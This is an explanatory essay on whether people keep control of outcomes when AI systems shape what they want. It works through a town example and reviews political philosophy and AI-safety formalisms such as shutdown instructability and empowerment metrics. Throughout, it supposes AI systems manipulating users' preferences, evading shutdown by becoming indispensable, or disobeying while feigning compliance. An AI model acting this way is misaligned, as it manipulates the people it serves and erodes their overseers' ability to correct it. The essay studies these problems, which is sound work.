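# Human control over outcomes when AI systems shape what people want

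## What it means to control an outcome, and how AI reaches the wants behind it

Human control over an outcome means, roughly, that what happens depends on what people want. A tenant, for example, controls the colour of the bedroom wall but not the rent. Much of the discussion of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about protecting this kind of control, so that people can steer the results whatever machines end up doing. This definition becomes harder to apply when machines can also change what people want. AI systems already argue with people, choose what appears on their screens and keep them company, and any of these can shift a person's wants. An outcome can then match what people want exactly, even though an AI system largely determined those wants. It is unclear whether people still control such an outcome, or what is missing if they do not.

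In a simple example, a town owns an empty site and has two plans for it, a park and a block of flats. The residents vote, and the council, which is honest and competent, builds whatever the majority wants. Nearly all the residents take advice from the same AI assistant on things like dinner and tax forms, and lately on the site. The majority votes for the park, so the council builds the park, but it would have built the flats if they had won.

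### Wants, beliefs and goals

A preference, or want, is a disposition to favour one outcome over another, such as a view of trees over a view of balconies. A belief concerns how things are or what an option will lead to, such as that new flats would bring rents down. The two are easy to confuse from outside because a change in either can produce the same vote. Suppose a resident supports the flats because she cares about cheap rents, and the assistant convinces her that the flats wouldn't lower rents. She switches to the park, though what she cares about hasn't changed. She might also switch because, after months of conversation, she no longer cares about rents. The first change helps her get what she wants if her new belief is true, whereas the second changes what she wants.

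A goal is an outcome that someone has set out to bring about. People also have preferences that they never make into goals, such as a preference for good weather. A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A common example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't.

People can also have preferences about how their preferences change, and an AI designer might try to respect those. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences shift as they use AI systems, describes one such meta-preference, "bounded influence", which is that a system should not move a person's preferences too far or too fast. A resident with no opinion on parks could still want this limit. The formal version sets one cap on any single shift and another on the total over a period. The paper's example is a recommender system, the software that picks what a user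 sees next. The system optimises for immediate enjoyment and serves more and more short, fast videos, which may reduce its users' appetite for anything long. The paper accepts that preferences change naturally, but warns against large or rapid changes driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off.

Three words for what the assistant might do to her also need separating.

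- **Influence** is any effect on what someone believes, wants or does. The assistant mentions that voting day will be dry, and a resident who would have stayed at home goes out and votes.
- **Persuasion** is influence that works by putting considerations to someone, who can weigh them and say no. The assistant sets out the case for the park: shade, drainage, cost.
- **Manipulation** is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. The assistant raises the subject of the park with a lonely widower only late at night, when he agrees to almost anything.

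Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, and some cases are hard to classify. A true but frightening photograph of a flood gives a resident a reason to want better drainage, but it may also stop her thinking about anything else. Influence is also much weaker than control. An advertisement that persuades one shopper in a hundred to buy influences shoppers without controlling any of them.

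### Why so much depends on the word "control"

People set very different standards for what it would take for the arrival of advanced AI to go well. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates two ways of improving the future. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing means getting a better future once humanity has avoided them. A standard based on survival alone requires only that humanity still exists and has not permanently lost its power.

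Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on risks from AI, starts from a similarly low bar in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses "Safety" to mean avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems go rogue, meaning they seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. If we avoid this but gain none of the main benefits of superintelligent AI, he calls the result a "costly non-failure". He hopes for a better outcome but would accept this one if necessary.

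Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a more demanding target, a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Its provisional list of what such a society needs includes people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Anyone who holds that standard can use it to object that an AI system is deciding for people what they want. If the standard is only that people stay alive and in control, this objection applies only if the AI's influence counts as a loss of control.

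The town's case fits Carlsmith's definition only partly. He lists manipulating users among the rogue behaviours, but his central cases are flagrant ones, in which nearly all the humans involved would see that something was going horribly wrong. A gentle drift towards parks is not flagrant. If the company behind the assistant had intended the drift, the assistant would not be rogue on his definition either; he leaves bad uses of AI by human actors to an appendix on edge cases. He also excludes voluntary transfers of power to AI. Suppose the town votes to let the assistant make all its planning decisions from now on. The town has not lost control in Carlsmith's sense if the vote is voluntary, but the assistant has behaved as a rogue if it manipulated the residents into it, unprompted. The answer therefore depends on where manipulation begins, which is the disputed point. Carlsmith built the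 definition to think about superintelligent agents going rogue, and it would have to be changed before it could serve as a test for the town.

Political statements use "control" in yet another way, to mean control of the machine. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, insists that humanity must remain in control. It explains this as the authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe and override AI systems. It also objects to manipulation, but covers that and emotional attachment under a separate heading about protecting human experience. The town could therefore meet every demand about control, with a reliable off-switch in the council chamber, and its residents might still never want to press it because of what the assistant had told them. In a poll published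 with the declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The voters in that 80% could easily have different ideas of what being in charge involves.

### Control as setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve those goals reliably. By a goal they mean a desired state of the world, or a set of such states.

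Under these qualifications, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. Someone whose goal is to win an honest lottery is not in control even if they win, because luck is not reliable. Faster-than-light travel is excluded because it is not a plausible goal for anyone. Otherwise, what counts as plausible or reliable depends on the setting, and the definition leaves that judgment to whoever sets the goal.

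They call whoever sets the goals an entity, which may be a person, a company or a whole country, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. An entity in control needs four things:

1. It can set goals, and re-set them when circumstances change.
2. Its system runs a working loop of sensing the surroundings, deciding and intervening.
3. The system has enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The authors borrow the term "requisite variety" for this from the cybernetician Ross Ashby.
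4. The parts of the system pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole.

In the town, the residents are the entity, and the ballot, the council and the builders are the system. The council counts the votes correctly, has the money and does as the voters ask. Judged only on whether it gets what it set out to get, the town does very well. If the assistant has damaged anything, it is mostly the residents' goal-setting, by changing what they want. It may also have damaged their sensing, by changing what they believe. Chin and colleagues describe a voter as someone who needs representative information about the world to vote in their own interest, and a personalised feed as a filter on that information.

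This improves on definitions that consider only whether people get their way, but how much is less clear, because of how the paper formalizes control. The function f(g, s) takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a particular goal g if it has some system available for which f(g, s) is "yes". It is in control without qualification if it only ever sets goals, and uses systems, for which the answer is "yes". The paper's prose describes an entity that can *freely* set goals, but the formula leaves out that condition. Because f doesn't account for where g came from, a town that took its enthusiasm for the park from the assistant gets the same "yes" as a town that has wanted a park for forty years.

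They come closer to the difficulty with what they call goal shift (other writers say goal drift), the gradual change in an entity's priorities and objectives. Their examples include a person who watches extreme content online until he quits his job and joins an extremist group, and a research community that slides from trying to publish good research to trying to publish a lot of it. Goals should sometimes change. A traveller who refuses to re-route around a traffic jam, for example, misses the flight. They arrange goals in a hierarchy, with ideals at the top and day-to-day operational goals at the bottom. On their account, an entity loses control through a goal shift when the new goals are unattainable or when pursuing them threatens goals higher up. The radicalised man may still want a fair and peaceful society, but his daily actions now work against it, so he has lost control even if he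 achieves every one of his new aims.

In the town, this test can detect some losses of control. Suppose the residents have long wanted a place where their children can afford to live, and the assistant has talked them into a park that makes this less likely. Their vote no longer serves their own higher goal, and Chin and colleagues can call that a loss of control without any theory of manipulation. But suppose the assistant has also changed the higher goal, so that the residents no longer mind much whether their children stay. Their goals are now consistent and attainable, and the council attains them, so the test detects no loss of control. The more thoroughly the assistant changes what the residents want, the less conflict there is for the test to detect. Chin and colleagues reasonably say that control, as they define it, doesn't tell us whether goals are good. Their definition also doesn't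 settle the separate question of whether goals that another agent has manufactured are still the entity's own to set.

The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. The town's assistant doesn't have to be superintelligent or have any aim for the site; a tilt towards parks could be an accident of how its makers trained it. It also argues that AI can widen the range of goals people consider as well as narrow it, by turning up options nobody had thought of or making old ones affordable. If the assistant points out that the site has room for both a small park and some flats, it gives the residents more control than they had.

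### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three losses people could suffer when AI systems seize power for themselves.

**Domination** is illegitimate power over someone, where power means the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. **Incapacitation** is the loss of the power to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that matter. **Disenfranchisement** happens to humanity as a species when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

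The residents are plainly not incapacitated. They aren't obviously disenfranchised either, because they vote and the council obeys. Bales discusses almost exactly their situation in a footnote. Following the political theorist Steven Lukes, he notes that you can exercise power over people by bringing their preferences and beliefs into line with your interests. He adds that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by doing this to humans. He says this isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar issues, and that much of his discussion applies to it too.

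Domination seems the nearest fit. If the assistant can change how residents vote by changing what they want, it can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and the remaining question is whether that power is legitimate. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without having to respond to those interests. By that measure, a good result for the town wouldn't show that the assistant's power was legitimate, since nobody may have been able to stop it from doing harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that the bare ability to control others can dominate them. On his view, an assistant that could swing any vote in town would already be a problem, even if it had never done so. Bales takes no side on Pettit's claim and concentrates on power that AI systems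 actively exercise, because he thinks more reflection is most useful there.

### Three channels

The assistant can influence what the residents want through persuasion, curation and companionship. Persuasion means discussing the site with them, making a case and answering their objections. Curation means selecting which facts, pictures and neighbours' opinions they come across. Companionship means keeping them company over months or years, until they care about the assistant's good opinion as they would about a friend's.

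## Counterfactual accounts of control

People can get what they want without controlling the outcome. The winner of a fair lottery does, for example, because wanting to win makes no difference to the draw. Counterfactual accounts of control therefore also consider what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

A kindly ruler is a harder case than a lottery, because it is no accident that the ruler's subjects get what they want. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) discusses this case by drawing on a republican tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American Revolution. Writers in that tradition compared the ruler's subjects to a slave with an indulgent master. The slave may do as he likes, but only for as long as the master is willing. The seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".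 The American colonists had a similar complaint in 1766. They got what they wanted when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after their objections, but they were enraged that Parliament also declared it had full power to bind them by its laws.

In Pettit's view, a ruler of better character doesn't solve the problem. Even a ruler whose kindness is a settled virtue, and not the effect of a passing motive such as wanting a good name in history, can become corrupt or have a weak moment, so the subjects still depend on the ruler's will staying as it is. Pettit also considers putting the state under a robot that has no will of its own and does everything citizens might wish, and he gives two reasons against it. First, the robot couldn't keep the law up to date with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. Second, unless people could question the robot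 and decide whether to keep it, later generations would live under the will of whoever installed it. The first reason is a prediction about technology, and AI has improved a great deal since 2019, but the second would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake.

### Consent, command and control

Pettit compares three conceptions of how a state might follow the wills of its citizens. On the consent view, each citizen agrees to the arrangement, either by joining it or by staying when they could leave. He objects that people can agree to their own domination, as when someone accepted slavery to live in Rome, and that nobody can count on another country letting them in. On the command view, the citizens form one collective will and the state carries it out. But some citizens won't share that will, and the state dominates them. He prefers a control view, on which citizens share equally in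 limiting how the state uses its power. They don't have to agree to each decision or give the orders themselves.

His everyday example of control is a person who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only with a week's notice. One Friday she demands it back and the friend refuses. He has interfered with her, but on terms that she set, so he doesn't dominate her. The example also suggests that a person can be in control of an outcome even when it isn't what she wants at that moment.

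Citizens never set terms for the state as a person can for a friend, and they share the state with everyone else, so popular control needs more conditions. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2012) requires an influence on government that is individualized, unconditioned and efficacious, and that pushes the state in a direction people find acceptable. Individualized influence belongs to each person, not only to the public as a group, which in practice means that individuals can contest decisions. Unconditioned influence doesn't depend on the goodwill of those in power, and citizens secure it by being ready to resist. Efficacious influence reaches policy without lobbies or electoral pressures distorting it.

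The direction condition is needed because people can have a lot of influence without steering anything. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) account of Pettit's theory gives the example of a man standing in the road waving his arms. If he isn't a police officer, he will change how people drive, but he can't make the traffic go where he wants.

Pettit later describes the same requirement as an equally accessible system of equally acceptable influence. By his test, that influence is strong enough if citizens who lose out can treat an unwelcome decision as tough luck, like a natural accident, rather than as the work of a hostile will. A resident who wanted the flats can do this if she lost a fair vote, but not if the council never meant to build them.

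### The autocrat who doesn't care

The political scientist Sean Ingham works with a much simpler definition. According to Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, the people have control over policy in some domain if, for any particular policy in that domain, it would become policy if it were their collective will. In symbols, for a domain D:

for every x in D, W(x) □→ E(x)

Here W(x) means that the people collectively want x, E(x) means that x becomes policy, and the boxed arrow means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". A council that would build the park or the flats, whichever the residents wanted, satisfies this condition for a domain of those two plans. If the council would never leave the site empty, the residents don't have control over a domain that includes that option.

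Ingham argues against the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who claimed in 1942 that the people don't rule in a democracy, partly because most citizens have no definite opinion on most political questions. Ingham accepts the point about citizens but denies that the conclusion follows. He imagines an autocrat who can appoint and dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker fears for his job and adopts whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants, so the autocrat clearly controls monetary policy. Ingham says the autocrat still has control even if he doesn't care about the details and has no view on them, because if he did form a view, the banker would hear of it and comply. It would be strange to say that the autocrat gains control over the bank only when he starts to care about it.

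So people can have control without using it. Pettit (2024) also allows that citizens can control government on an active or a standby basis. Unused control matters to people who don't hold it, too. Ingham's example is a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves the editors alone. Nobody doubts that he controls the coverage, and he may not stay indifferent. The argument doesn't assume that officials are preparing for opinions citizens will one day form, since citizens might never form any.

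Without a further condition, this definition would give control to things that can't want anything. If mountains had desires, their surroundings might change to match them, but real mountains don't control anything. Ingham therefore requires that the controller be capable, in the actual world, of having a will. An autocrat in a coma fails this condition, even if his ministers would carry out any wish he formed. Apathetic citizens meet it because they could form a view if they tried. It is less clear how much capacity is enough. A resident may have relied on the assistant for her opinions for so long that she has lost the habit of forming them, but the condition as stated probably still counts her as capable.

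People can have the power to vote and still have no control over policy, so a definition of control can't leave out what they want. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, imagines a country where anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. These candidates all have the same views on policy, which most people outside the class reject, and they would rather lose than change their views. Voters can remove any official, but the replacement will do the same things. A taxi passenger, by contrast, never touches the wheel but controls where the taxi goes, provided the driver would take him to whichever feasible destination he wanted.

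The driver might obey because he needs the fare, or only because he is obliging. Ingham's definition allows either reason, which separates him from Pettit. By Ingham's definition, people would have control over policy under a despot who would do whatever they wanted, but not under one who merely shared their tastes. Pettit would say that they have control in neither case, because the obliging despot could stop obliging them. The same disagreement arises over an AI system that reliably does what people ask. Ingham's definition requires only that it would do so across the range of things they might ask for, while Pettit's also requires that people have some way of making it do so.

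### Trimming desires to fit the options

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had already seen why an account like this has to consider options that nobody wants. If people are free whenever nothing frustrates their wants, a slave can become free by giving up every desire that his master won't satisfy, even though he is as much a slave as before.

Pettit's paper on Berlin, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), describes options as doors. Thomas Hobbes holds that a person is free in a choice if the door they prefer is open, while Berlin requires every door to be open. In the argument for Berlin's view, door A is open, door B is locked and you want to go through B. You are not free to choose between them. You can't unlock B, so you talk yourself into wanting A. If only the preferred door had to be open, you would have made yourself free without changing either door, which is absurd.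 IEET's *Freedom* gives the example of a prisoner who adapts his preferences to the warden's, and who may feel less frustrated but is still in prison.

Ingham's definition rules out this move in the same way, because it covers every policy in the domain, not just the one people favour. If the council would never build the flats, the residents can't gain control over the choice by coming to prefer parks, whether or not the assistant taught them to. An AI system that couldn't supply what people wanted, and made them content with what it could supply, might seem to leave them in control but would fail the test.

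In a handout on the same theme, Pettit extends the argument to doors that have a doorkeeper. An unfriendly doorkeeper would close door B, while a friendly one, like the kindly ruler, would leave it open. If open doors were enough for freedom, you could free yourself by flattering the doorkeeper until he became friendly. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as freeing yourself by changing your desires, and concludes that nobody should have the power to close the doors.

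But suppose that every option is available, nobody is in a position to remove one, and someone else determines which option you want. The council will build whichever plan the residents prefer, and the assistant determines which one they prefer. Every conditional in Ingham's definition is true, so by that definition the residents control what the council builds. Ingham accepts this kind of result, even for an autocrat whose adviser can talk him into anything. The adaptation argument doesn't give a reason to reject it, because that argument is about unavailable options. The prisoner is unfree, however contented he is, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. The residents could have the flats if they wanted them, but because of the assistant, they don't.

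Pettit's account can deal with some versions of this case. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Removing an option can include something like agenda-setting, and misrepresenting one can include manipulating how a person understands it. An assistant that knowingly lies about what the flats would do to rents is therefore interfering, and so, arguably, is one that stops the flats from ever coming up. But suppose the assistant describes both plans accurately and, over several months, makes a resident care less about rents. It hasn't obviously done any of these things to her options. An objection would have to be about how she came by her new preference, which none of these definitions covers.

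### When the majority has no single will

A town, unlike an autocrat, does not have a single will. The obvious definition of "what the people want", as what the majority wants, can fail even if every citizen has clear and consistent preferences. Ingham shows how with an example in which a government must choose between escalating a war, ending it and keeping it at its current level, and the citizens fall into three groups.

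| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End | Keep |
| Doves | End | Keep | Escalate |
| Centrists | Keep | Escalate | End |

Any two of the groups make a majority. The all-or-nothing group and the centrists would rather escalate than end the war. The all-or-nothing group and the doves would rather end it than keep it going as it is. The doves and the centrists would rather keep it as it is than escalate. So whatever the government does, a majority thinks some other option would have been better. This is Condorcet's paradox, or a majority cycle. An option that does at least as well as every other in these majority comparisons is a Condorcet winner, and here there isn't one.

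The political scientist William Riker concluded that "the will of the people" is often an empty phrase. Mackie, a critic of Riker, explains that on this reading of the paradox, cycles could also make the outcome depend on the order of the votes, which leaves it open to agenda control. In the war example, the citizens might vote on two of the options, and then on the winner against the third. If they start with escalating against ending the war, escalating wins and then loses to keeping the current level. If they start with ending against keeping, ending wins and then loses to escalating. If they start with keeping against escalating, keeping wins and then loses to ending. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three results without changing anyone's preferences.

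Cycles are a problem for Ingham's definition because it begins with "if it were their collective will", and in a cycle it isn't clear what that will is. Adding a rule for combining preferences doesn't easily fix the definition. Ingham explains that any account of how a government responds to its citizens that covers these cases has at least one of three odd implications: the government treats citizens unequally, it sometimes chooses a policy when everyone prefers another one, or it sometimes switches from one policy to a second just after the first has become more popular than the second.

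Mackie has argued that cycles are rare in real politics. Ingham thinks that this depends on the kind of choice. If the residents only have to decide how much of the site should be park, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, then the median resident's ideal is a Condorcet winner. But if they have to divide a budget between three purposes, and all have a similar taste for compromise, there is almost never a Condorcet winner, and a tiny change in preferences can remove any that exists. When there is more than one thing to decide, people can trade. Each gives way on what matters less to them, and together they outvote whatever the current plan is. Statistical studies have found no conclusive evidence of cycles in real electorates, but they looked at choices from finite lists of options, and the budget result is about choices along a continuous range.

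A counterfactual account has its own reason not to rely on cycles being rare, since it concerns what would happen if people wanted other things, and some combinations of wants they might have are cyclical. According to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, paradoxes like these arise in a large class of methods for combining preferences. In *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, Ingham (2018) similarly argues that even if cycles never occur, the theorem threatens the populist view of democratic legitimacy, on which policy should follow the popular will.

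Ingham repairs the account by attributing control to majorities rather than to a single popular will. In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham (2016) gives a formal sense in which majorities can have control even when every policy has a majority against it. He adds a game-theoretic model in which they exercise control even over politicians who only redistribute. In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, he argues that many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

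A simplified version shows how this can be consistent. Say that a group has control if any policy that all its members ranked first would be enacted. Any two majorities of the same population share at least one member, and that person can't rank two different policies first. Two majorities therefore can't demand different policies, and a government can be prepared to obey every majority. In the war example, no majority agrees on a first choice, so the government can pick any of the three options without taking control away from anyone. If the doves persuaded all the centrists to rank ending the war first, the war would end.

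On this version, it matters a great deal who decides when no majority has formed. The assistant could affect what the town builds without winning a majority for any plan. If it kept the residents divided between the park, the flats and a mixture of the two, the council could choose any of the three, and every majority of residents would still have control.

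## Formal measures of human control in AI safety research

To train an AI system to leave people in control, designers need a definition of control precise enough to compute. They also can't know in advance everything that people will want. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how much people could achieve across a range of possible goals, including goals they don't actually have.

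To compare these measures, suppose the council lets one resident decide what goes in a corner of the site. The form offers a pond, a vegetable patch and a playground, and the council will build whichever she ticks. She first wants the vegetable patch. After months of conversation with the assistant, which never misdescribes anything, she wants the pond, ticks that box and gets it.

### Non-obstruction

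Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit the idea of non-obstruction to the AI researcher Alex Turner, who proposed it in 2020. An AI system is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't make people worse at achieving any goal in some set S. In symbols:

for every goal P in S, V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

Here V_P is how well things go, by the standard of P, when people pursue P as best they can. Whoever applies the test chooses the set S, and a broad set hedges against not knowing which goal is right. Turner offered the idea as a reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible, meaning they accept correction from humans and don't manipulate them.

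The test detects an assistant that misleads the resident. If it told her that the playground's box was the one for the vegetable patch, she would be worse at getting a patch with the assistant on than with it off. The result is less clear when the assistant changes what she wants, because the definition doesn't specify when she must have goal P, and therefore which of her wants to use as the baseline. If she must want the patch when she fills in the form, she ticks that box and gets it, so the assistant hasn't obstructed her. If she only has to want the patch at the start, she ends up with a pond and has failed to get the patch. The test then registers the change, but it would equally count against an assistant that showed her some ponds and let her discover that she liked them.

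### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt put the idea into a causal model of the simplest correction, telling a system to shut down. Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot acts first (D1), for instance by steering the conversation. The human then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or doesn't. The chatbot decides how to respond (D2) and either shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running. The human's utility, U, measures how well things have gone by the human's own values.

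A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human were to ask for shutdown, for whatever reason, the system would certainly shut down, along with any other agents it had created.
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human knows] < E[U with S = 0 | what the human knows], then H = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that they would be better off with the system shut down.
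- Caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting down wouldn't leave the human below a neutral level of utility, which the model sets at zero. This stops a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does so. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

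Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction in this model by considering changes that give the human a new utility function and the behaviour that goes with it. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot might stop asking it to shut down. The system is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U with S = 0] after each of them. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant afterwards. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance.

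The theorem partly confirms a conjecture by Michael Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The paper also shows why correctly guessing what people want isn't enough. One of its example chatbots manipulates the user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks, yet it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user only wanted to be obeyed, the expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

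These conditions mostly don't cover the resident's change of mind. Carey and Everitt concede that a shutdown-instructable system could still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The assistant has also already persuaded the resident by the time she could ask it to shut down, and shutting it down wouldn't restore her old preference. She will tick the pond either way, so vigilance doesn't require her to do anything. Caution could cover the change, but only if someone judged the pond by her old preference and set the neutral level at what the patch was worth to her.

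Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, which the model takes as given. If that function changes along with what the person wants, nothing has gone wrong by these definitions. Carey and Everitt also note a practical problem, which is that a designer who knew someone's true utility function could build a system to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. They hope designers can approximate vigilance in other ways, such as by having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan.

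Obedience may be easier to achieve. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to construct goals that give a system no reason to resist updates. The method scores each action on how well it would have served the original goal if the system rejected updates. In simple navigation puzzles and code-writing tests, systems with these goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. However, a system that accepts any update will also accept one from people whose wants it has changed.

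### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't mention goals at all. Empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world, which is the most information that her choice of action could carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every way she might choose an action, including at random.

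The resident's outcome is most uncertain if she is equally likely to tick each of the three boxes, and that uncertainty is log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. Knowing which box she ticked removes all of it, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits. Her empowerment would fall to 1 bit if the council ruled out the playground, and to zero if the council built a pond whichever box she ticked.

This measure doesn't fall when the assistant changes her preference, because the three boxes still lead to three different outcomes. Her actual choice may now be completely predictable, but the maximum doesn't depend on how she actually chooses. Heitzig and Potham (2025) remark in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that the pattern of choices that reaches the maximum has no real use. Measuring the information in her actual choices instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the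 result would be zero both for her, once she was sure to tick the pond, and for a neighbour who had wanted a pond all her life.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham think that power is about achieving goals, so they put goals back in. They call their metric ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. It is roughly a count of the goals a person could reach:

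W = log2 Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum is over every possible goal g, and V(g) is the probability that she would reach g if it were her goal, given her own limits and what the AI and other people do. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. At that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

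The resident is sure to get whichever outcome she wants, so she again has log2(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.58 bits. Unlike empowerment, ICCEA power accounts for mistakes. If the form were confusing and she ticked the right box only 80% of the time, her power would drop to log2(3 × 0.8²), about 0.94 bits. An AI maximising empowerment would offer her as many options as it could, whereas one maximising ICCEA power would stop before a longer list caused too many mistakes. In one simple model, the second AI offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, that is about 19.

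The model doesn't represent where goals come from. The AI has no information about people's actual goals and doesn't estimate them. It treats each person's goal as an independent random draw that might change at any time. The assistant therefore can't affect the resident's goal in this model, and her power stays at 1.58 bits when she switches from patch to pond.

A new habit would lower her power, because the model allows for people acting partly out of habit. Suppose that after months with the assistant, she ticked the pond automatically half the time. She would be certain of getting a pond if she wanted one, but would have only a 50% chance of getting either of the other options if she wanted that instead. Her power would be log2(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), about 0.58 bits. In practice it may be hard to tell a habit from a preference, since a resident with either one keeps ticking the pond. Her measured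 power falls by a whole bit if the modeller treats the assistant's effect as a change in her behaviour, but stays the same if the modeller treats it as a change in her goal.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated one simulated human from the square it was trying to reach. The robot had no information about that goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is some evidence that an AI can be useful without knowing what people want, although the robot had no way to change the human's goal in that grid.

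### Adding up power across a population

A town needs a measure that covers many people at once. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive one from a list of axioms. One of these, neutrality, requires that a person's power depend only on how attainable the various goals are, and not on which goals they are. They then combine each person's power, I, into a total for the population:

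P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. If ξ = 1 and two residents can each choose between two outcomes, each has 1 bit and P is −log2(½ + ½), which is zero. If an AI took away the first resident's choice and gave the second a million options, P would be −log2(1 + 0.000001), slightly below zero. No number of options for the second resident could make up for the first one's loss. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven other residents couldn't make up for it.

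The full objective also covers the future:

L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^t · 2^(−ηP_t))^ρ]

P_t is the population's power at time t, and γ, less than 1, gives later times less weight. The parameter η (eta) penalises power that is uneven over time, and ρ (rho) penalises uncertainty. Based on toy cases, Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to usually divide resources fairly evenly and to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

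In a vote, though, each person's power depends on what the others want. The formula for one resident's power averages over all the goals her neighbours might have, rather than using their actual goals. Suppose the assistant persuaded nearly everyone else in town to prefer the park. A resident who still wanted the flats would now have almost no chance of getting them, but her measured power wouldn't change. The measure can therefore miss a loss of influence even for someone whose own wants haven't changed.

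### Whether it is enough not to reward influence

Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave people's actual goals out of their measure. They argue that people's goals change, that observers can't reliably identify them, and that any prediction of them is uncertain. If an AI doesn't need to know what the resident wants, it can't act on a wrong guess.

It also gains nothing by giving her a goal that is easier to satisfy. Suppose that the council might run out of money for soil, so she has only a 50% chance of getting the vegetable patch if she asks for it. An assistant rewarded when she got what she wanted would have an influence incentive, because it would do better by persuading her to want the pond instead. Her ICCEA power, by contrast, is log2(1 + 0.25 + 1), about 1.17 bits, whether or not she changes her mind. The assistant could raise it by finding cheaper soil. An AI with this objective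 would also have a reason to keep the patch available, which would help her if she regretted the change before the council started digging.

But an AI with no reason to change what people want may also have no reason to avoid changing it. In both papers, the probability that the AI takes an action depends only on how much power people would have afterwards, so it takes equally empowering actions equally often. If the assistant had ten equally empowering ways to talk to the resident about the garden, and nine of them would gradually change what she wanted, it would choose one of those nine 90% of the time.

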